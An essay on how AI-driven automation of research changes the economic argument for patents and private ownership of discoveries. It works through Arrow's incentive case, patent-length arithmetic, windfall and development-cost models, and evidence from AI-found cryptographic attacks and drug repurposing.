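# How automated research changes the case for private ownership of innovation

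## The incentive argument for owning innovation

A patent is a legal right to stop other people from using an invention for a limited time, usually twenty years from the date of filing. It lets its owner charge more than competition would allow, and the usual justification is that the higher price pays for research nobody would otherwise do. People defend the profits of innovative companies, and the fortunes of their founders and investors, in much the same way. In each case, the argument is that society tolerates private ownership of discoveries because the incentive it creates leads to more of them.

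The incentive argument developed when research meant paying people for years of work that often failed. AI systems now do a growing part of that work. If they come to do most of it, some of the costs that ownership is supposed to repay may shrink, while others may move elsewhere. How much of the argument still holds depends on which of its assumptions automation changes.

### Why ideas are hard to sell

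Ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for anyone else. Every farm in the country can use a better method of crop rotation at the same time, but they can't all use the same tractor. Whether an idea is nonrival doesn't depend on how easily it leaks. A drug formula is nonrival even while its maker keeps it secret, though the maker's commercial trouble starts when a rival chemist works out the formula from the pill.

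In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow treats an invention as a piece of information. Telling one more person costs almost nothing, so once an invention exists, the best price for society is about zero. Any higher price excludes people who could have benefited at no cost to anyone. But an inventor who expects a price of zero has no commercial reason to invent. Property rights restore that reason by letting the inventor charge for the invention, though Arrow argues that the better they work for the inventor, the less everyone else uses the invention.

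Without legal protection, the first buyer of an invention can copy the information and undercut the inventor. Even making the first sale is difficult, because a buyer cannot tell what the information is worth until the inventor reveals it, and by then the buyer has it for free. A patent helps because the inventor can reveal the idea and still forbid its use. But Arrow thought that no law could make information fully ownable. If elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat, everyone who uses the metal for that reason owes something to the tester. So, arguably, does the next inventor, who sees the result and examines chemically related metals, and so do that inventor's customers. No workable patent system could track all those debts. The problem is worst for basic research, because its main use is as an input to other people's research.

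Risk makes the shortfall worse. Nobody can predict what a project will yield, and insurance against failure would weaken the inventor's incentive to succeed. Large companies can partly offset this risk by running many projects at once, so profits from the successes cover losses from the failures.

The capture share, the part of a discovery's total value to society that its owner receives, is a convenient measure of the problem. Patents are meant to encourage research by raising this share (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2016, *Patents and Research Investments*). In a small model in Arrow's paper, the owner receives less than the full value even under a perfect patent, as some made-up numbers illustrate.

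Suppose a competitive industry sells a product at its cost of $60, and buyers want 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price, so they buy 40. An inventor cuts the cost to $50 and licenses the method to every firm. The royalty cannot exceed $10 a unit, because firms can go back to the old method. The price stays at $60, and the inventor collects $400, which is the entire benefit. If the invention instead cuts the cost to $10, the most profitable royalty is $45, which lowers the price to $55 and raises sales to 45 units. The inventor collects $2,025 and buyers gain about $212, so the capture share is roughly 90%. If the research had cost $2,100, it would have been worth doing for society, but the inventor would have turned it down. A further $1,012 or so of possible benefit is lost because buyers who value the product at more than $10 but less than $55 do without it. Real capture shares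 should be lower than in this example, since patents expire and competitors learn from the product.

### The six premises

It takes several more steps to get from this market failure to a case for private ownership, and defenders tend to run them together. Separated, they are:

- P1: Discoveries are costly to make and cheap to copy.
- P2: Without the power to exclude others, their makers cannot recover the cost.
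- P3: Too few discoveries would then appear.
- P4: Exclusive rights bring enough extra discoveries to outweigh higher prices and blocked follow-on work.
- P5: No other way of paying for discoveries does as well.
- P6: Those who receive the returns would otherwise withhold effort, capital or risk-bearing.

Economists often present Arrow's paper as the foundation of the case for patents, as Cuntz, Fink and Stamm (2024) do in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* when they describe the received wisdom. But Arrow's paper supports, at most, the premises about cost, copying and underproduction (P1 to P3). Arrow came close to denying P5, because he concluded that getting the right amount of research would require funding from the government or some other body not governed by profit and loss.

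P2 is weaker than it looks because patents are only one way to keep competitors off. Surveys reviewed by Cuntz and colleagues suggest that companies often get more of their return from being first, secrecy, or sales and service than from patents, though this varies a good deal by industry. A head start tends to matter most in electronics, and patents in the life sciences. So P2 may hold for a new drug, which a competent manufacturer can imitate for years, but fail for a gadget that will be out of date before a copy reaches the shops.

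P3 also doesn't follow from P2 by itself, because people make discoveries out of curiosity, for prestige, or because a university pays them to. Arrow observed that most basic research already took place outside industry. P3 therefore has to be read as the claim that people would make some discoveries anyway, but fewer than are worth making.

With P4, the argument moves from theory to measurement. An exclusive right is useful for marginal projects, which would not go ahead if the expected reward were slightly smaller. For all other projects, it rewards work that would have been done anyway, and buyers pay a higher price for nothing in return. The right length for a patent depends on how many projects are of each kind, but Budish and colleagues reviewed the literature and found almost no credible evidence on how research spending responds to a longer term. It is just as hard to tell whether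 patents help or hinder follow-on work. A patent application has to disclose the invention, which spares other researchers from repeating the work. But a product may also depend on patents held by many different owners, and somebody then has to negotiate with all of them. The simple royalty model above includes neither effect, because the only harm it considers is a high price.

The best argument for P5 is that, as Cuntz and colleagues point out, a patent system lets people working at the technical frontier choose which projects to pursue, and they know most about the opportunities. A ministry knows less and has to guess. Arrow conceded that a public funder would struggle to decide how much to spend and how to keep researchers efficient, and C. J. Hitch gave an example in a comment printed with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps would announce a contest for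 a new aircraft, companies would build prototypes at their own expense, and the winner of the flight tests would get the production contract. By the time Hitch was writing, the Air Force chose a winner from drawings and reimbursed its costs. Companies promised too much, and the winner had no competitors once it was chosen. Hitch's warning about government contracting is fair, but the older contest also paid for aircraft out of public funds and did not depend on giving the winner a patent. His example therefore counts against cost-reimbursement contracts more than against public payment.

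P1 to P5 concern discoveries and how to pay for them, whereas P6 concerns the people who ultimately receive the money and what they would do if they received less. Arrow's discussion of risk bears on P6. Shareholders can limit their risk by buying small parts of many companies, so society can find people to bear the risk of research without any one of them holding an enormous stake. But managers who own only a sliver of the company no longer bear the full result of their decisions, and may slacken. Arrow thought bonuses, profit sharing and prestige could soften this dilemma but never remove it. Someone who defends large fortunes on incentive grounds therefore has to show that a concentrated stake brings out effort or judgement that a salary and scattered shareholders would not. Pointing to a shortage of people willing to take risks is not enough, because many small shareholders can share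 the risk.

### Patents, profits and fortunes

People use the six premises to defend patents, the profits of innovating companies, and the concentration of those profits in a few hands. These three things are quite easy to separate, though public argument often treats them as one.

A company with no patents can earn large profits from a two-year lead, and abolishing patents would not affect those profits. A company can also hold valuable patents and profit from them without creating a large personal fortune, if several million people own its shares through pension funds. A government could leave patent law unchanged and tax the largest holdings heavily. That would harm research only if P6 is true, and P4 alone would not settle the question. Conversely, if P6 is true, investors may refuse to finance a drug trial without the prospect of a very large return, but a health ministry could provide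 that return as a prize, with every manufacturer free to make the drug.

Whether a profit acts as an incentive depends on whether it is economic rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a resource in supply. The standard example is the payment for a bare plot of land in the middle of a city. The plot will be there whether the tenant pays a million dollars a year or nothing, so a tax on the payment would not reduce the supply of land.

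Quasi-rent is income that looks like rent once an asset exists but was needed to get the asset built. A chip factory might cost $20 billion to build, cost $1 billion a year to run, and sell $4 billion of chips a year. The owner would keep it running for anything over $1 billion a year, so the other $3 billion looks like surplus. Taking that surplus away would not close the factory, but nobody who saw it happen would build another.

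Most income from a discovery could be either rent or quasi-rent, and its size alone does not show which. If one research project in ten succeeds and each costs $100 million, the successful one has to bring in $1 billion for the ten to break even, before any reward for waiting or bearing risk. Income up to that $1 billion is quasi-rent, even if it looks like luck when the successful project is viewed alone, and cutting it would reduce future research. Income beyond what investors needed to expect in order to fund all ten projects is rent, and the incentive argument does not justify it. Automation could move the dividing line without changing the income. If the same ten projects came to cost $10 million each, the income needed to repay them would fall to $100 million, and the rest of the $1 billion would need some other defence.

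Some defenders of private ownership argue that inventors deserve what their inventions earn, or that people have a natural right to the products of their own minds, and neither argument relies on incentives.

### What "most research done by AI" would mean

Automated research here means research and development in which AI systems do most of the work of forming, testing and writing up ideas. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5. A level 3 system chooses and runs its own experiments on a question that people have set. A level 4 system frames subsidiary questions, tests hypotheses and reports conclusions within a broad field, while people set the goals, the budget and the ethical limits. Only a level 5 system identifies important problems without human direction. Wide use of level 4 systems would be enough for automated research, and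 people would still choose its goals and fund it.

The clearest measurements come from AI companies' own research. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. At OpenAI, agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, although researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. The outside evaluator METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined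 tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set the company's priorities and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. University science appears to be further behind. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use.

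These figures measure who does the work, whereas P1 is about what the work costs. A laboratory could hand every task to machines and still have a very large bill to recover. In mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and by October the median was $2,400, as The Rundown AI reported. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000 a year, about the salary of a very well-paid scientist, though supplying its own staff presumably costs OpenAI less than the list price. The money goes on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI systems run on. Cuntz and colleagues make the same distinction in discussing AI and patents. They separate the legal question of whether any human contributed enough to count as the inventor from the economic question of whether research comes to need far fewer real resources.

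## Patents when inventing becomes cheap

AI systems may lower both costs in the premise that discoveries are costly to make and cheap to copy (P1). If only the cost of making discoveries falls, inventors need less protection. We can use the economics of patent length to work out how much less.

### How long a patent has to last

The standard account of patent length goes back to the economist William Nordhaus, who described it in 1969 as a trade-off. A longer patent encourages some inventions that would not otherwise be made, but it also prolongs monopoly prices on those that would have been made anyway. The best length is the one at which the gain from an extra year equals the loss. Budish and colleagues define the gain as the number of extra inventions times each one's value to society after research costs. The loss arises on every invention that people still want when its patent would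 otherwise have expired.

The arithmetic for a single project is simpler. Call the cost of the discovery F, the yearly profit under exclusivity π and the interest rate r. In today's money, T years of profit are worth (π/r)(1 − e^(−rT)). The break-even term, at which those profits just repay the cost, is therefore:

T = −(1/r) ln(1 − rF/π)

With a profit of $20 million a year and an interest rate of 5%, the formula gives these terms:

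| Cost of the discovery | Break-even term |
|---|---|
| $2 million | 5 weeks |
| $20 million | 1.0 year |
| $100 million | 5.8 years |
| $200 million | 13.9 years |
| $300 million | 27.7 years |
| $400 million or more | never |

The patent term needed to recover the cost grows faster than the cost itself because later profits are worth less today. At a 5% discount rate, a permanent patent earning $20 million a year is worth $400 million, so no patent that expires can repay a cost that high. F also has to include the cost of failed projects. The formula assumes that sales begin on the first day of the patent, which is wrong for a drug that spends years of its patent term in trials.

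### A discovery with a price

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview recently found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way of proving who sent a message) designed to withstand quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers include researchers at the university. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. The model built the attack using a hidden symmetry it found in the mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. The one researcher supervising it was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering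 a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

An invention that cost $100,000 and earned only $100,000 a year would recover its cost in about a year. But the $100,000 excludes the researcher's week of work, the cost of training the model and the cost of projects that fail. Checking can also be expensive. In a companion project, which also cost about $100,000, Claude improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that the result was right, and Anthropic estimates that learning the field, checking the claim and preparing the paper took several hundred hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, 300 hours would add $60,000. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key.

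The attack on HAWK is good evidence about the cost of research but weak evidence about patents, because a patent would not have paid for the discovery whatever it cost. The attack had no obvious buyers. Its benefit is that people will not rely on a standard that is weaker than they thought, and patent law generally does not cover mathematical methods. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in July, presumably because a public demonstration of its model was worth more than $100,000 to it.

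### The windfall argument

The economist Gaétan de Rassenfosse (2026), in *Patents after the Invention Machine*, thinks the main problem AI creates for patents is that it drastically lowers the cost of producing one more candidate invention. Patents may then grant broad exclusive rights over inventions that would have been made anyway. In those cases the patent holder receives a windfall, funded by monopoly prices that do harm. Most discussion of AI and patents has instead been about whether a machine can be an inventor.

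On the break-even figures, a 20-year patent that earns $20 million a year is worth about $253 million to its owner. If the discovery cost $20 million, the first year repays it and the other 19 bring in a windfall of about $233 million without changing anyone's decision to invent. Buyers pay for that windfall, and the higher price also shuts some of them out, as in the royalty example earlier. With straight-line demand, that further loss is half the profit, or $10 million a year, which comes to about $116 million in present value over the 19 surplus years.

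Döttling, Emery and Zhao (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection for AI-Generated Output*, get a similar result from a formal model in which a company chooses between AI and skilled people. If AI is cheap enough, intellectual property can have no purpose, or serve only as a subsidy for employing people. According to Purdue University's *AI, Innovation, and the Fight Over Intellectual Property* (2026), this is more likely to affect patents than copyright, because people often want books written by humans but mostly want inventions to work.

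Cuntz and colleagues, in a 2024 paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and the Swiss patent office, accept this reasoning in the extreme case. If innovation consisted only of inventing, with no equipment to buy beforehand and no product to develop afterwards, an AI-made invention would be a free public good and nobody would need an incentive. They think total costs are unlikely to fall that far, partly because AI systems are themselves expensive to run. They also cite a study that found deep learning made research more capital-intensive. De Rassenfosse's position is closer to theirs than it first appears, because he exempts industries such as pharmaceuticals, where turning a concept into a product remains costly. He and Cuntz's group disagree mostly about how many industries resemble pharmaceuticals rather than cryptography.

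It is hard to shorten patents for cheap inventions, even though that would seem to be the remedy. The international agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, requires patents to last at least 20 years from filing. And if AI-made inventions got a shorter term, applicants would avoid describing their inventions as AI-made. In *AI-Generated Inventions*, de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman (2023) note that when the US patent office began giving patents on business methods a second review in 2000, applicants reworded their applications to avoid the category. The three suggest some ways round this, such as a fee that rises with each new invention from the same machine, or a voluntary fast track in which an office certifies a machine as a reliable source of patentable inventions and grants its patents sooner, but they expire earlier. They warn that limits of this kind would still need careful drafting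 to comply with the treaty.

### Harder projects become worth trying

There is also an economic reason to hesitate before shortening patents: cheaper research lets companies attempt projects that used to be too expensive. After a tenfold fall in costs, a project that would have cost $2 billion costs $200 million. At a profit of $20 million a year, it needs 13.9 years of exclusivity to recover that cost, just as the old $200 million project did. If a government had cut patents to one year because the old projects had become cheap, companies would never attempt the new one.

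Whether this objection succeeds depends on how many harder ideas remain. The following model uses made-up numbers to illustrate this. Every idea in a field would earn its owner $20 million a year under a patent, and ideas differ only in cost. Each is worth $30 million a year to society while the patent lasts and $40 million a year once anyone can use it. The number of ideas that cost less than a budget c is A × c^k, where A sets the size of the pool and k sets how quickly that number grows with the budget. If k is 0.2, doubling the budget brings 15% more ideas within reach.

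A longer patent raises the reward for every idea, and companies carry out all those that cost less than the reward. Write s for the yearly value of an idea that is free to use, and d for the yearly loss while a patent keeps some buyers out. The best length then satisfies:

1 − e^(−rT) = ks / ((k + 1)d + kπ)

With k at 0.2, the right-hand side is one half and the best patent lasts 13.9 years, giving each owner $200 million. Suppose 1,000 inventions appear at that length. Making patents about five weeks longer would add $1 million to each owner's reward and bring in one more invention, worth $500 million to society after subtracting its research cost and the loss from its own patent. But the extra weeks would also cost society $500,000 on each of the existing 1,000 inventions, or $500 million in total. This loss equals the gain from the new invention, as the Nordhaus trade-off requires.

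If all costs fall tenfold, the number of ideas costing less than c rises by the same proportion at every c, so only A changes in the model. The formula for the best patent length does not include A, so the best length is still 13.9 years. The number of inventions rises to about 1,585, and five more weeks of patent protection would still increase it by 0.1%.

The result is different if the pool of ideas runs out. If no idea in the field cost more than $500 million before costs fell tenfold, the most expensive one now costs $50 million, and 2.7 years of exclusivity would repay it. Any longer patent would raise prices without producing more inventions.

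| | Best patent length | Inventions | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall in costs | 13.9 years | 1,000 | $33 billion |
| After it, harder ideas continue | 13.9 years | 1,585 | $53 billion |
| After it, no ideas beyond the old $500 million | 2.7 years | 1,201 | $10 billion |

A real pool of ideas would thin out gradually, so the best patent length would probably fall by less than in the bottom row. It could even rise if lower costs opened up a field with unusually many expensive ideas.

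AI is unlikely to lower all costs equally. If it lowers them only for projects that were going ahead anyway, the best single patent length does not change in this model, because the marginal project costs the same as before. The owners of the easier inventions keep the savings. Large windfalls therefore show that one patent length for every invention is a wasteful way to pay for the hard ones, but they do not by themselves show that patents are too long. A government would gain a lot from being able to tell easy inventions from hard ones.

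### How many ideas are left

*Growth and Intellectual Property* (Boldrin and Levine, 2006) gives the best available estimate of whether the pool of ideas thins out. Both economists are critics of patents, but here they use a standard model in which patents do some good. An idea goes ahead if λφρ/w is at least 1, where λ is the size of the market, φ is the share of the idea's economic life spent under monopoly, ρ is the ratio of its revenue to its cost in a market of standard size, and w is the price of research labour. Dividing w by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so their results about growing markets also apply to cheaper research.

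The best level of protection depends on how much total revenue grows, in percentage terms, when slightly poorer ideas become worth pursuing. That percentage corresponds to k in the illustration. If it stays constant as the standard drops, the best level of protection stays the same, but if it shrinks, protection should shrink too. Boldrin and Levine measured it using the fees that German patent owners had paid to keep their patents in force, which give some idea of what the patents were worth. Among the least valuable patents the figure ranged from 0.14 in pharmaceuticals to 0.32 in engines, and it was generally higher among more valuable ones, as expected if the percentage shrinks as the standard drops.

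They conclude that patents should last about ten years, though their printed formula gives closer to 13 with the inputs they seem to have used. They also estimate that protection should fall by roughly 2.5% when the market is 10% larger. If that rule held for a change as large as a tenfold fall in costs, the 13.9-year patent in the illustration would shrink to about 6.6 years.

One weakness of these estimates is that Boldrin and Levine could observe what patents were worth but not what the research had cost, so they had to assume that every invention within an industry cost the same. A more serious weakness here is that their data cover only inventions that people made and patented. Cheaper research adds ideas that weren't worth pursuing before. There are no patents on those ideas to examine, so the estimates depend on the assumption that the same pattern holds for them.

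Their other evidence is mixed. If the pool did not thin, a growing market should draw a growing share of the population into research. Between 1890 and 1980 the US population grew by 1.4% a year while patents per person grew by only 0.1%, which suggests thinning. But research spending by companies and universities rose from 0.9% to 2.0% of US national income between 1963 and 2002, and Boldrin and Levine admit that on this measure they cannot rule out that the pool keeps up. Economists often take rising research spending and flat productivity growth as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a working paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues listed in Charles River Associates' *IP Literature Watch May 2026* (2026), disputes this.

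Cheaper research may lead companies to attempt less ambitious projects. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, with each company choosing how far apart the old ideas are. In the model, when the price of AI is falling relative to wages, more companies enter research, but they combine ideas that are closer together. The extra research would then be spread across many modest projects, few of which need a long patent.

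The projects that companies start would be better evidence. If automated laboratories take up work they had turned down as too expensive, the marginal-project objection is right about their field. If they mostly do the old work for less, the case for shorter patents gets stronger. Total spending is a cruder test. In the illustration, it rises by more than half if there are still harder ideas to pursue, and falls by more than two thirds if the ideas run out. The rapid growth in OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher fits the first case, but a company racing its rivals would spend more in either case.

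The most direct test of whether longer patents increase research would be to change the length of protection and measure the effect. Budish and colleagues review studies of a 1988 reform in Japan, of new drug patent laws in 26 countries, and of major changes in 60 countries over 150 years. None found that stronger patents led domestic companies to do more research. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most inventors sell worldwide and one small country's patent law barely affects their reward. A study by David Abrams implied that an extra year of protection raises patent filings by 66%, but applicants may have timed their filings to benefit from the new rules. Using data on cancer drugs, Budish and colleagues roughly estimate that each extra year increases research by 7% to 24%. Their estimate relies on the very strong assumption that shorter trials encourage research only by leaving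 more of the patent to run. The illustration above implies about 6%, so its value of k is not obviously too high. All these figures come from research done by people, and AI systems may not use up the pool at the same rate.

### When copying gets cheaper too

The other half of P1 is the cost of copying, which AI may also reduce. Cuntz and colleagues note that AI could make it easier to reverse-engineer products, which would lead companies to rely more on patents. They add that AI might also let companies tailor products to each customer in ways that are difficult to copy, which would have the opposite effect.

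Chardet is a free program that detects a text's character encoding. Its licence, the LGPL, requires modified versions to keep the same terms. In 2026 its maintainer used Claude to rewrite it from scratch and released the result under a more permissive licence, as the Linux news site LWN reported. The new code was less than 1.3% similar to any earlier version. According to *Clean Room Coding in the Age of AI*, an analysis by the law firm Reed Smith, such a rewrite might once have taken a team of engineers many months, but one developer with AI can now do it in less than a week. The original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence because they knew the old code well, in a complaint that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. Claude had also been exposed to the old code, as Reed Smith points out, so prior knowledge may partly explain the speed.

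Copyright protects code as written, so a true rewrite can avoid infringing it. A patent on the underlying method would also cover the rewrite, so patents become more attractive relative to other kinds of protection when software is easy to imitate.

But it does not follow that patents should be long. Without a patent, an inventor has only the time before copies arrive to recover the cost of inventing. Suppose a product cost $30 million to invent and earns $20 million a year. It breaks even in about 19 months, so a two-year head start is enough. If AI cuts the cost of inventing tenfold, the product breaks even in eight weeks. If AI also cuts the head start tenfold, to ten weeks, the inventor still recovers the cost. The inventor needs legal protection only if the head start shrinks by more than the cost of inventing does, say to one month, and even then eight weeks of exclusivity would be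 enough. Faster copying is therefore a good reason to have some patent protection, but not to keep the term at 20 years.

For costly research, designing around a patent is a more serious problem than fast copying. A rival may use AI to search for a version that does the same job without falling under the patent's wording. The owner then keeps the patent but loses part of the market. If yearly profit drops from $20 million to $5 million, a $20 million discovery takes 4.5 years to recover its cost instead of one, and a $200 million discovery never recovers it, however long the patent lasts. The owner of the more expensive discovery would need a broader patent, but that would also restrict more of the people trying to improve on the invention.

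### Paying for the machines that invent

When the UK patent office refused to accept an AI system as an inventor in 2019, its deputy director wrote that a machine was unlikely to be motivated by the prospect of a patent. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Invents—But Should It Get Patents, Too?*, answers that the people who build machines do respond to money. If they or their customers can patent what an AI system invents, the system is worth more, so developers put more effort into building it. The reward encourages this earlier work even if inventing itself costs almost nothing.

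This is a problem for the windfall argument because it changes which cost the patent has to repay. de Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest treating an invention machine and everything it produces as one "mega invention", with a high cost to build the machine and a low cost for each result. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that a machine costs $10 billion to build, and that each invention then costs $1 million and earns $20 million a year. If the machine produces 1,000 inventions, each has to earn back $11 million, which takes less than seven months. If it produces only 50, each has to earn back $201 million, which takes 14 years. In the second case, income that looks like a windfall on a $1 million invention is mostly quasi-rent, which investors had to expect before they would build the machine.

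Abbott's argument is therefore strong for a specialised machine with few valuable results, and much weaker for a general-purpose model that makes thousands of discoveries. The developer of a general-purpose model also earns money from usage fees. The $100,000 cost of the HAWK attack was calculated at prices that already include Anthropic's charge for using its model. An outside customer who ran the same project would have paid that sum even if the result could not be patented or there was no result. Developers of such models still gain from output patents, because customers will pay more for research they expect to profit from. But the same models also write software and answer letters, and the more of the models' cost those uses cover, the less developers need to recover from inventions.

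## Testing and development costs that remain

A company with an idea for a drug still has to test it on patients, get it approved and manufacture it. AI has so far done less to lower these development costs. Experiments remain expensive and slow, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026*.

Suppose a drug costs $20 million to discover and $180 million to develop, and earns $20 million a year under exclusivity. At an interest rate of 5%, the owner breaks even after 13.9 years. If AI cuts the cost of discovery by 90%, the total cost falls from $200 million to $182 million and the owner breaks even after 12.1 years. Even if discovery were free, breaking even would take 12.0 years. If a government cut exclusivity to two years because discovery had become cheap, the owner would recover only about $38 million of the $182 million.

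Development also takes time, and the patent term runs during trials. If trials take eight of a patent's twenty years, the remaining twelve are worth about $180 million on the day sales begin. If trials took six years, the remaining fourteen would be worth about $201 million. So cutting two years from trials would benefit the owner slightly more than making discovery ten times cheaper, which saves $18 million.

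### Bottlenecks in research

The economist Benjamin Jones has a more general model of the same problem. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks it can take over, how productive it is at them, and how badly the remaining tasks hold up the rest. The rate of progress is proportional to a kind of average of the output r at each task:

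(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The number θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. If θ were 1, the formula would give the ordinary average of the tasks' outputs, and brilliant work on one task could make up for failure on another. Jones thinks −1, which gives the harmonic mean, is more realistic. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one output becomes infinite, the ordinary average also becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean only rises to 2.

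Laboratories can also move money between tasks. When θ is −1, if tasks that use a share s of the budget become free, progress per dollar rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s)². Half of this effect comes from spending the savings on the other tasks, and half from the free tasks no longer slowing progress. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely productive at everything in that third, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25. If AI could do only half of that third, because laboratories still need buildings, electricity and telescopes, the factor would be 1.44.

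Progress speeds up much more if AI takes over work that people do now. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of the human tasks would multiply progress by at most 4, and automating 90% would multiply it by at most 225. AI would have to take over roughly half of these tasks to speed progress up tenfold.

In the drug example, discovery accounts for 10% of spending. Jones's formula implies that making it ten times cheaper would yield about 15% more progress per dollar, and making it free would yield about 23% more. The break-even arithmetic gives 10% for the tenfold fall because it assumes that every drug needs a fixed amount of discovery. In Jones's model, a company can do more of whatever has become cheaper, for instance by screening more molecules before choosing one to test. After the tenfold fall, discovery would take up about 3% of the budget, so nearly all the income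 from a drug patent would pay for development.

These results depend heavily on θ. Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a negative value in every one, with a median of about −1. But those estimates come from differences between the people on a team, and swapping one scientist for another may be a poor guide to adding a machine. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones also points out that computing per dollar has improved by a factor of about 10^17 in fifty years, while the productivity of the whole economy has roughly tripled. That is good evidence that being very good at a few tasks isn't enough, but weaker evidence about systems that can do most tasks, and Jones's own figure of 225 shows how different that case could be.

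AI can do much more of its own testing in some fields than in others. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that programs such as Lean, which check proofs automatically, have greatly reduced the cost of validation in theoretical computer science. The attack on HAWK was similarly easy to check.

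Untested ideas may accumulate where tests need a laboratory. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they spent most of this time on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check what AI produced. This suggests that testing isn't keeping up in many laboratories, but it doesn't show how many of the hypotheses are worth testing. Progress could also speed up while the backlog grows. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

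The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent, without telling it the team's unpublished answer. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the agent returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked the team's own first. Penadés could recognise it as correct because his laboratory had already done the experiments, whereas another laboratory would still have had five hypotheses to test.

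### What the evidence on patents shows

P4, the premise that exclusive rights do more good than harm, is most likely to be true where testing is expensive. New uses for old drugs are a good test case because they often cost little to identify, but the trials are expensive.

Metformin is an example. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for diabetes in 1995, and cheap generic versions arrived in 2002. Cancer specialists then began to find hints that it might prevent or treat tumours. A company could probably have patented that use, but doctors would have kept prescribing the generic. The company couldn't have seen which prescriptions were for cancer, and its clearest legal case would have been against the patients. No company wanted to pay for a trial to find out, and it is still unclear whether metformin works against cancer.

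*Missing Markets for Innovation* (Budish, Durvasula and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same pattern in 990 drugs that the FDA first approved between 1985 and 2014. Until generics arrive, one company makes all of a drug's sales, so it profits from any new use it can prove. The FDA approved 511 new uses for these drugs, all but 23 of them before exclusivity ended.

Publicly funded papers on each drug continued at about ten a year after exclusivity ended, and only privately funded ones became rarer. This suggests that companies hadn't run out of good ideas by then, or hurried the known ones through before the deadline. Companies also turned to pills that combine the old drug with another, which a generic version of the old drug can't fully replace. The chance of an approval for such a pill more than doubled in the year exclusivity ended.

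Drugs with longer exclusivity also gained more uses. Companies usually file their main patents before trials begin, so a drug with short trials has more protected years left when it goes on sale. Each extra year of exclusivity brought about 0.02 additional uses per drug, or 3.8% of the average. In the earlier illustration of patent length, an extra year brought only about 1% more inventions, so drug testing may respond more strongly to exclusivity than that illustration assumed.

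The 3.8% figure is right only if the length of the first trials is unrelated to a drug's potential for new uses, which may well be false.

About three quarters of the new uses are in the same broad area of medicine as the original use, so a drug whose first trials were short probably faces short, cheap trials for its other uses too. The drop when generics arrive is better evidence because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

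Budish, Durvasula and colleagues also estimate that between 200 and 800 new uses are missing, with a total value of $2.5 trillion to $10 trillion. They calculate this from a hypothetical 5 or 20 more years of enforceable protection for about 2,000 drugs, valuing each new use at $500 million a year. Nobody has observed a 20-year extension, and the total doesn't subtract the cost of the trials or the harm from higher prices. The estimate gives a rough idea of how much the missing uses could be worth, but it can't settle P4.

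This is probably the closest precedent for automated research. If an AI system proposed thousands of new uses for generic drugs, companies would have the same problem they had with metformin, plausible ideas but no way to recover the cost of a trial. But the study compares exclusivity with no reward, so it doesn't show that exclusivity works better than a publicly funded trial. It also provides little evidence about products that need no trial.

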